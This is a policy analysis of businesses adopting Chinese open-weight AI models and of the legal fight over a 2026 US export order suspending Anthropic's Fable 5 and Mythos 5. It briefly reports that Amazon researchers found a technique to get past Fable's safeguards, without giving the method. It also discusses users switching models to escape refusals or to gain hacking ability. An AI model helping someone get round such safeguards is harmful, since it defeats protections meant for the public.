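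Anysphere trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, further on code and sold the result as Composer 2. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that Anysphere advertised performance comparable to the top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere named the Chinese base model only after an outside developer had identified it. It has since told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but it has set no timetable.

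Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### What other executives said

These three companies are probably not typical. In August 2026, the trade publication IT Brew interviewed executives and specialists about open-weight models. The resulting article, Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026), describes such models as "far from the norm" in business outside a few niches. Scott Likens, PwC's chief AI engineer, said they were among the top three subjects his clients raise, but he had not seen companies use them at scale.

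Most of the companies in the article were still testing open-weight models. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear, which makes software for IT departments, was deciding whether to send some prompts to one. He cited cost, shorter delays and the risk of an AI lab launching a competing product. Rajeev Singh of Smartsheet, which sells work-management software, mostly used Anthropic and Amazon models and saw open-weight ones as a hedge against unpredictable prices. Harman Kaur of the security company Tanium was evaluating Inkling, a model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. She said that Chinese models "tend to perform better" but was unsure whether Tanium should offer them to its customers.

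Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said two kinds of company are most interested in open models. Some are in regulated industries, such as finance and healthcare, and need to keep data on their own premises. Others have finished experimenting, have a lot of traffic and want to cut the cost of serving it.

### Six motives and what they require

| Motive | What the company gains | What it must supply |
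|---|---|---|
| Price | A smaller bill for each request | Tests of whether the cheaper model is good enough |
| Customisation | A model trained for its own task | Training examples, engineers and computing time |
| Custody of data | Requests stay on machines it chooses | Servers, access controls and security monitoring |
| Speed | Shorter waits for users | Spare capacity for busy hours |
| Independence from a supplier | Nobody can withdraw the model | A tested replacement and a check of the licence |
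| Freedom from refusals | Legitimate requests go through | Its own filters and monitoring for misuse |

Price and refusals need a longer discussion. The other four motives explain why a company might want open weights, but most of them give it little reason to prefer Chinese models.

Customisation is the partial exception, because a company that plans to train a model further wants the strongest base it can get, and for most of 2026 that was Chinese. Anysphere downloaded a model for free, trained it further and could set its own price for the result. At Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, model costs had cut the gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June, so serving customers cost $1.50 for every dollar they paid. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, as Constantin reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (2026).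 But customised models need replacing, because Moonshot has released three newer models since K2.5 and Anysphere can benefit from them only by repeating its training on a new base.

Custody of data matters most to banks and hospitals. Airbnb gets only some of this benefit, because its guests' messages go to an outside provider, though one in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of data reaching China. But an American company's hosted model would also keep the messages out of China, so custody is unlikely to be Airbnb's main reason for using Qwen. Custody could be decisive for a hospital that has to keep records in its own building, but the hospital would then need staff to secure its own machines day and night.

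A smaller model usually answers faster because the machine has fewer weights to process for each token. A company that chooses its own machines can also place them near its users and avoid sharing them with other companies, but it has to pay for enough capacity to handle the busiest hour. Airbnb's assistant handles about one new conversation a second on average. If the busiest hour brings three times as many, Airbnb needs enough machines for three a second, and most of them will be idle at night. Idle machines can do work that isn't urgent, such as summarizing calls, but there must always be enough capacity to respond immediately to urgent requests, such as those from guests locked out of their apartments.

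Suppliers can disrupt a customer's business by restricting how it uses a model, even without cutting off access. Telnyx, an infrastructure company, used one of Anthropic's best models to power 1,000 AI agents on a subscription priced at $200 per employee, until Anthropic stopped allowing that kind of third-party use, according to ChinaTechNews's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). The US order of June 2026 gave customers a stronger reason to want a model that nobody can withdraw. Chinese weights remove these risks for the copy a company already has, but create others. The committees' report says that some large commercial users must negotiate separate agreements under new licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Anysphere's second thoughts suggest that American politics may be the more immediate problem.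 DoorDash's six-month estimate also shows that a company can become dependent on a free model by building it deeply into its software.

### Renting against owning

ChinaTechNews gives July prices for roughly a million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words. Anthropic charged $50 for Fable, Moonshot $15 for Kimi K3, Z.ai $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek 87 cents for V4-Pro. A company that switched from Fable to GLM-5.2 therefore paid 91% less per output token, without buying any hardware.

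Chinese models are not always cheaper. OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5 in 2025, less than Moonshot charged for Kimi K3 a year later. The listed prices also apply only to the developers' own services. A company that does not want to send its data to China has to rent the same weights from another host at that host's price.

Owning the machines pays only at high volume. As an illustration, suppose a company buys a server with eight processors to run GLM-5.2. At about $40,000 per processor the server costs $320,000, or $8,900 a month over three years. Electricity adds about $1,100 a month, assuming that the server draws 10 kilowatts and power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Part of an engineer's time might cost $10,000. The total is $20,000 a month, however much the company uses the server. If F is that fixed cost and P is the rental price of a million output tokens, owning becomes cheaper above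 a monthly volume, in millions of tokens, of

V = F / P

| Alternative to owning | Price per million output tokens | Monthly output at which owning breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $50 | 400 million tokens |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 1.3 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 4.5 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.87 | 23 billion |

The GLM-5.2 row is the fairest comparison because the company gets the same model whether it rents it or runs it on its own server. To produce 4.5 billion tokens a month, the server would have to generate about 1,700 a second continuously. A modern server can probably reach that rate when it is busy, but few companies have constant demand day and night. Renting an open-weight model is therefore usually the better choice for a company that only wants to save money. Owning the server makes more sense for a company that also needs custody of its data or protection from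 withdrawal.

The calculation leaves out charges for input, which can be larger than those for output. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average request on the routing service OpenRouter in late 2025 had about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, as it did for Anthropic's 2025 models, including input at this ratio of 15 to 1 quadruples the rental bill. The break-even volumes then fall to a quarter of those in the table, or to somewhat more than a quarter if the provider discounts repeated input. The company's server also has to process the input, so it reaches its limit sooner.

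*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar et al., 2025) compared the cost of running nine open-weight models on-premise with the cost of using hosted ones. Small models that fit on a $2,000 graphics card broke even within about three months. Kimi K2, which needed $240,000 of hardware, took 8.7 months to break even against Anthropic's expensive Claude Opus 4 but 69 months against GPT-5, which is longer than most companies would want to use the same AI hardware.

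Even these results are optimistic for large models, because the calculation leaves out staff and maintenance costs and compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of with the same weights rented from a host. It also assumes the machines are fully used throughout working hours, which for Kimi K2 means about 507 million tokens a month. The paper suggests large models can make sense for companies that process more than 50 million tokens a month, but at that volume Kimi K2 would take more than seven years to pay for itself, even compared with Opus 4.

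The price of a token can also be a small part of the cost of a task. Suppose that a task takes 20,000 output tokens, which cost $1.00 from Fable and 9 cents from GLM-5.2, and that an employee spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt. If Fable succeeds 90% of the time and GLM-5.2 70%, and failed attempts are repeated, the average cost of a finished task is

Fable: ($1.00 + $5) / 0.9 = $6.67

GLM-5.2: ($0.09 + $5) / 0.7 = $7.27

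GLM-5.2 ends up costing more than Fable when someone checks each result. Without the checking, a finished task would cost $1.11 with Fable and 13 cents with GLM-5.2. Cheap models therefore suit work that nobody checks item by item, which almost certainly includes Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries.

Companies can also divide a job between models. According to ChinaTechNews, Cursor estimated that building a web browser would cost a little over $10,000 using only OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but $1,339 using a mixture of Composer and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Cursor sells Composer, so it had an incentive to choose a flattering example. The mixture still included an expensive American model, which fits Singh's idea of sending only the simple tasks to open-weight models.

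### Why the adoption figures disagree

Depending on the measure, Chinese models either dominate the market or hardly register in it.

| What was counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All tokens on OpenRouter, year to November 2025 | Chinese open-weight models: 13% |
| Tokens of leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | Chinese models: 73% |
| Downloads of about 1,500 open language models, to March 2026 | Chinese models: 56% |
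| Open-weight models in scientific papers that used one model family | Chinese models: 60.5% |
| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2025 | American models: about 93% |

The first two rows both describe OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models handled nearly 30% of its traffic in some weeks and averaged 13% over the year. People sometimes quote the 30% as China's share of AI use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the figure of more than 70%, which is a share of open models only. Open models made up about a third of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025, so 73% of them is about a quarter of the total. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese, so China's share has probably risen since then.

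OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because most are developers who want to switch easily between models. The data does not include a bank's use of OpenAI's models under a direct contract, or a company's use of Qwen on its own servers.

Downloads are an even weaker guide to business use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. An automated test that downloads a small model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, largely because of its small models. Among large models, Lambert and Brand found that the American models gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, and Nemotron 3 Super, from Nvidia,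 had exceptionally many downloads for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected.

The congressional report uses a lower figure, 41% of downloads over the preceding year. Lambert and Brand's numbers work out to about 62% for the year to March 2026. The periods may differ, and the lower figure probably counts other kinds of model, such as image generators, which Lambert and Brand left out.

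Researchers choose open weights because they often need to look inside a model or run it thousands of times. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Qwen in 62% of the 2026 papers that used several model families. But such papers often compare many models, so including Qwen does not mean the researchers preferred it.

At the other extreme, the 93% figure from the research institute RAND (2026) is based on visits to chatbot websites and mostly reflects consumers and office workers who use ChatGPT and similar services. An Airbnb guest who talks to a Qwen-based assistant doesn't visit a Chinese website, so the figure excludes all 80,000 of those daily conversations.

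Spending data have a similar gap. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Kulp that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate and tended to jump when a new Chinese model attracted attention. But Airbnb pays a hosting company, not a model developer, so its invoices may not show that it uses Qwen. Spending figures will therefore understate the use of open-weight models, probably most for large companies with their own engineers.

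Together, the figures suggest that Chinese models lead among open-weight models, receive a substantial minority of the traffic from developers who shop around, and are still uncommon in ordinary companies. The figures predate Ergo, which Amazon released eleven days after the committees complained on 20 November that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance the market wanted.

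### How often refusals are the reason

The evidence that companies choose foreign models to escape restrictions is thin. The figures above don't show why anyone chose a model. Chesky mentioned speed and price, and Anysphere advertised performance and cost. The executives quoted by Kulp talked about cost, delays, competition and data, but not refusals. In writing to DoorDash, the two committees recognised several reasons for using Chinese models: capability, lower cost, customisation and less reliance on a few suppliers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). They did not list refusals, although the same announcement says that companies and cyber defenders should not have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and Chinese ones.

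The best quantitative evidence concerns entertainment. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 52% of the tokens handled by open-weight models on OpenRouter were for roleplay, a category that includes interactive fiction, games and adult material. They suggest that users prefer open models for roleplay partly because these models are less constrained by content filters. That is plausible, but the researchers could not read the conversations and did not ask users about their motives. Price could also explain the preference, since open models are cheaper and roleplay uses a lot of tokens. The categories come from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts. All of these came from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, so the sample may overrepresent people who care about price.

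A preference for fewer filters does not explain the choice of Chinese models, even if it explains most roleplay use of open-weight models. Roleplay made up only about 33% of the traffic of Chinese open-weight models, less than programming and technology together (39%). Users who wanted fewer filters mostly found them in open-weight models from outside China, which handled about 43% of all roleplay traffic in late 2025. Closed models handled 42%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese open-weight models.

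Companies that switch models to avoid refusals may also keep quiet about that motive. They gain nothing by announcing it, particularly while Congress is investigating such switches, whereas calling the new model "fast and cheap" is uncontroversial. Refusals could therefore matter more than the public statements suggest. But the clearest documented cases come from security work, as at Hugging Face, and an assistant that helps guests find their door code will rarely handle requests that a model would refuse.

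## Whether access to an AI model counts as an export

A customer who rents an American model depends on the American government as well as on the provider. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had not sent them either model; they had only typed questions and read the answers. If this kind of use counts as an export, the department can cut foreign users off from any hosted American model by sending its developer a letter. If it doesn't, the June order probably exceeded the department's powers.

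### What the law means by an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control exports of dual-use goods, software and technical information, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no licence, but one is required for certain items, destinations, buyers and uses, or when BIS tells the exporter directly that it needs one.

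The regulations cover four kinds of transaction that matter for AI models.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | An engineer in Seattle sends a model's weights to a server in Toronto |
| Re-export | Sending the item from one foreign country to another | The Toronto office forwards the weights to Paris |
| In-country transfer | Changing the item's user or use within a foreign country | The Toronto office gives the weights to another Canadian company |
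| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The engineer gives the weights to a Canadian colleague in Seattle |

A foreign person is a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The law treats a deemed export of technology as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

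The dispute over Fable depends largely on the word "release", which roughly means revealing the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not one. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read. An American company can therefore let a foreign employee in Chicago run a controlled program without an export licence, as long as the employee doesn't get its source code or the technology behind it.

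### From the letter to the lifting

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing the two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

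Lutnick's letter was far broader. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a licence requirement for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

The two sides gave different accounts of what led to the directive. The government had learned of a technique that Amazon's researchers used to get past Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access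 to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over flaws this small would halt nearly all new releases in the industry, but it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. Even a passport check would not have been enough to determine who was allowed access, because a French citizen with an American green card could lawfully use Fable but a French colleague on a work visa could not.

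Tech Policy Press reports that a second letter from Lutnick, sent on 26 June, removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it also had few enough users for the government to list them.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added its new classifier and promised to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required Anthropic to get the department's approval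 before selling a model to Americans. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government.

The government could also restrict access to models without sending a letter. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer said it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Customers had no more say in that decision than in Anthropic's shutdown.

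### The two legal grounds

The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

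The first provision fits the subject well, since a model that finds and exploits software flaws is plausibly an emerging technology essential to national security. It is less clear that the government followed the right procedure, because Section 4817 provides for agencies to identify such technologies together. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the controls on Fable and Mythos had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler may have had the second provision in mind, but if so, the government would have to defend the order mainly on military-intelligence grounds.

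Those grounds do not fit the order's scope well. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled, Harvard Law Review notes, and it covered every foreign person, including people from countries the provision does not mention. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer might work through an account in London, so a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade. Any control on an internet service faces this problem. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this basis. The risk of diversion does little to explain why the first letter had no exception for Anthropic's own staff, whom the company could identify.

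Even if the government overcame these objections, it would still have to show that Anthropic was exporting something, because both provisions work through controls on exports, re-exports and in-country transfers.

### Weights, answers and remote use

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the order might have controlled: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

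The weights are the easiest case, because giving them to a foreign engineer is probably a release of technology. But Fable's weights stayed on the servers when customers used it, so a control on the weights would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but almost none of its foreign customers. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

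A model's answers are harder to classify. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so some answers could be controlled technology. Suppose a foreign user gets a model to write working code for attacking a power grid. If an American consultant would need a licence to email that code abroad, it is reasonable to ask why an AI company should not need one too. On this theory, whether an answer is controlled depends on its content, however it is delivered.

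The theory is sensible but too narrow to justify the order. It covers attack code but not a translated recipe that a foreign user requests. To block both, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate them, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models without identifying any controlled answers or the items those answers would help someone build. BIS said in 2016 that potential access was not a release, and answers that nobody has requested look more like potential access.

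The third possibility, that any foreign use of a model is an export, fits the order's scope but contradicts BIS's earlier position. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no software or controlled technology. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the foreign user must not be able to download the software and must not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. A foreign user who asks Fable to summarise a report meets all these conditions.

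An agency may change its interpretation, but American courts expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons. The three opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June. Companies selling software over the internet had relied on these opinions for years, and the letter gave no public explanation of why AI was different.

Distillation is the government's best argument that AI differs from ordinary software. A rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so repeated access may eventually transfer much of what the weights can do. Using ordinary software does not transfer its capabilities in quite this way. Harvard Law Review answers that someone can also reconstruct source code from object code, with great effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. The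 comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation is a practical business method and developers have complained about it repeatedly. Even so, the risk comes from mass querying, which could justify limits on how much one customer may ask but hardly justifies treating a single question from a foreign user as an export.

Opponents of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access, and argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The office of Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in December 2025 that the existing act "does not explicitly address remote access" (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*). This is useful evidence of what legislators believed, but Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt, and a bill that has not passed does not change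 the law. BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but wrote this on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, whose text made the order harder to defend. The government had a decent argument about foreign staff who could handle the weights, a possible one about particular answers from the model, and a weak one about ordinary foreign customers, who were most affected.

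### The diffusion rule and published weights

An earlier attempt to control AI models, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, avoided the problem of remote use by adding model weights to the control list. It applied to unpublished weights whose training had taken at least 10²⁶ calculations, more than almost any model had used at the time. The rule also limited exports of AI chips by country.

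Under that rule, a developer might have needed a licence to copy its weights to a data centre in another country. A customer in Paris could still have queried the model on an American server, because the rule controlled the weights and did not treat the model's answers as copies of them. The rule also set a public threshold for every developer. The June letter applied to two named products of one company, so a competitor could not have told from it whether its own next model would need a licence.

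In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it, and Commerce said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Commerce did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so an unenforced control on model weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Lutnick did not rely on that control in his letter, and it would have given him little support because Anthropic's foreign customers never received the weights.

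According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the Biden administration's proposed AI rules "flawed and overly complex" but preferred them to what followed because they were at least predictable. Predictability may matter more to a foreign customer than how strict the rules are, because a company can plan around a strict rule if it can read it in advance.

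Neither the diffusion rule nor the wider regulations restrict weights that a developer has published. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes software and technology that is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on a public website is one way to meet this test. Requiring a licence to send someone in Canada a file that anyone there can download would achieve little, and the exclusion also protects the freedom to publish and read information.

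Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for Fable because so many people had access to the model. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, since Anthropic gave people access to Fable without distributing the model itself.

The exclusion strongly protects open-weight models, but only once their weights are published. Weights that a developer has finished training but not released are still subject to the regulations, and Commerce could try to use a letter to stop a release before it happens. Weights might also not count as published if their licence prevents users from passing them on. Because the exclusion is in Commerce's own regulations, the department could try to narrow it, as it has done for some encryption software. A broad attempt to control published weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

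### Three cases

Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform with Anthropic's Fable 5, has employees in Canada. Suppose a Canadian employee in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract and receives a page of text from Anthropic. Under BIS's earlier opinions, this is not an export because the employee receives no software or controlled technology, but under the June letter, Anthropic needed a licence to answer.

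If the employee moves to Legion's American office on a work visa, the letter still applies, but the government's case is weaker. The text no longer crosses a border, so the government has to call it a deemed export, which requires a release of technology or source code. If the employee later gets a green card, the restriction no longer applies, even though the question, the model and the answer are the same.

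Legion might not know that an employee is using Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to check sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that send requests to a model in the background. Some of these switch to the newest model automatically, so a business could have started using Fable on 9 June without anyone deciding to, and then had to find out three days later which of its staff were foreign persons.

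Suppose a researcher in Brazil downloads Amazon's Ergo. The entire model leaves the United States, and making software available for download abroad is ordinarily an export. But the researcher needs no permission, because Amazon has published the weights. American export law therefore restricts this kind of transfer the least, even though downloading the weights gives a foreigner the most control over the model.

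This makes sense because a control on a public file would be almost impossible to enforce. It also means that a Brazilian organisation worried about the US government does not have to choose a Chinese model. Once it has downloaded Ergo, it is about as safe from an order like the one in June as it would be with Kimi K3. If it rents Ergo from Amazon instead, the published weights still fall outside the export regulations, but other laws may apply to the service. For example, American sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud services.

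Suppose a German company subscribes to Composer 2, which the US company Anysphere made by further training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The regulations generally apply to items located in the United States wherever they came from, so the model's Chinese origin does not exempt it. The exclusion for published weights covers the ones Moonshot released, but not Anysphere's altered version unless Anysphere publishes that too.

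Composer's legal position is therefore much like Fable's. On BIS's traditional view, letting someone in Germany use it over the internet is not an export. Sending the altered weights to a server in Germany would be an export, but Anysphere probably wouldn't need a licence now that the diffusion rule is gone. BIS could require one by letter, and on the June reading, the letter could also cover the internet service. The German company would avoid the question by downloading K2.5 and doing the extra training in Germany.

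The results look like this, leaving aside sanctions and other laws:

| Transaction | BIS's earlier view | Reading in the June letter | If the Remote Access Security Act passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian queries a hosted US model | No export | Export | Not an export, but BIS can control it |
| A Brazilian downloads Ergo | Outside the regulations | Outside the regulations | Outside the regulations |
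| A German uses Composer over the internet | No export | Export | Not an export, but BIS can control it |
| Anysphere sends the altered weights to Germany | Export | Export | Export |

An export in this table needs a licence only if a rule or a letter requires one.

### How customers and commentators reacted

An American customer, Legion, brought the best-known legal challenge to the order, which was supposed to affect foreigners. It sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion described Fable in its complaint as integral to building and running its platform and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform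 Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from some presidential controls.

Commentators abroad quickly connected the order with sovereign AI. Two days after the shutdown, Kohli (2026) told Indian readers in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a model businesses had built their work around had disappeared overnight. Fable had been available for only three days, so most businesses can't have built as much around it as this suggests. The warning is more persuasive for future models, because a company that had used Fable for a year would have had much more to lose.

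In *The Anthropic episode*, the France-based legal scholar Théodore Christakis disagreed with the popular description of the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He argued that it may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one. The facts support his view, since the order covered every foreign person without singling out Europe, and Anthropic's shutdown also affected Americans.

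Woodward and Rogoyski worry that allies can lose access without warning. This is compatible with Christakis's argument, which is about the government's motive, because a British hospital that loses a model is in the same position whether Washington meant to hurt it or did not think about it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee that required notice before a shutdown would have helped in June, even if a later government could break it.

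Some of the sharpest criticism came from Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China also wanted to keep Britain from using America's best models. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, recalls that strict American controls on products such as night-vision equipment and communications satellites encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. Reinsch also warns that loose controls let dangerous technology reach rivals, and sees no clearly right level between too strict and too loose.

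Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its models as dangerous. He has a point, since Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the public out of concern about what it could do. But a company's honest warning about a model should not expand the legal meaning of an export, and if it did, companies would have a reason to stop giving warnings.

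### The law in December 2026

No court has decided whether access to a model is an export. Legion dropped its lawsuit after Commerce lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that other businesses building on American AI still faced the threat of a sudden shutdown. She had reason to stress the danger, but the government had not given up the power it claimed, and it had avoided a ruling on that power by lifting the order after 18 days.

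The Remote Access Security Act is also not yet law. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending at the end of June, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

The House text would provide a much firmer basis for an order like the one in June. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It does not require the user to be abroad, so a Canadian in Chicago who queries a model in Virginia would fit.

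The bill adds remote access to the activities that BIS can control, which already include exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. In several places it also replaces "export controls" with "controls". BIS could therefore restrict access to models without having to treat a model's answers as exports. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval. The bill does not require that customers be warned or compensated, protections that Legion and foreign users lacked.

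In mid-November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule on remote access, but it concerns computing power. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted American chips by renting them in data centres elsewhere. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of selling such access. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from evading the existing limits through data centres in third countries.

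Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that combines the speed and precision of chips. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Chinese firm's remote use of the chips triggers the requirement, but the licence is still for exporting the hardware.

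The rule therefore does not settle whether access to a model counts as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old exemption for remote access without entirely overturning the position behind it. If BIS were confident that remote use was already an export, it could have regulated the rental directly. It regulated the chips instead, which suggests some doubt, though hardware is also easier to count and inspect than internet traffic.

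If BIS wants to control models again, Mayer Brown suggests a published control under the temporary classification 0Y521, with technical thresholds that would apply to every developer. This would give companies more warning, but for hosted models it would still depend on treating access as an export. The Treasury could try to use its sanctions powers, which already reach some cloud services. According to Harvard Law Review, this route is even weaker than export law because a statute protects informational materials.

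Commerce could also send another is-informed letter, and the company that received it would probably comply before contesting it, as Anthropic did. A future order might affect fewer Americans. Anthropic and OpenAI now verify the identity of many security customers, and a provider that recorded every user's citizenship and residence status could cut off only the foreign ones. That would be better for American customers, but it would also make such an order easier for the government to impose, because American businesses would have less reason to object than they did in June, when the shutdown was worldwide.

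## Whether limits on domestic models work when foreign models are freely available

While the June order kept Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone cut off from Anthropic's models could download. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at long tasks with software tools and cost about half as much to run. That month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. The security newsletter Risky Business, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments no longer think they can keep strong hacking tools from malicious users, and agreed with them.

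If foreign models are freely available, it makes little difference whether a government order, a classifier or a vetting programme restricts an American model, because people who are blocked can use a foreign one instead.

### The substitution argument

Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. Foreign open-weight models are capable enough for the work that governments and developers want to prevent.
2. The safeguards on those models do not stop people from using them for it.
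3. People whom a domestic model blocks switch to a foreign one.
4. Limits at home therefore deny attackers little, but they cost domestic companies customers and the country influence.

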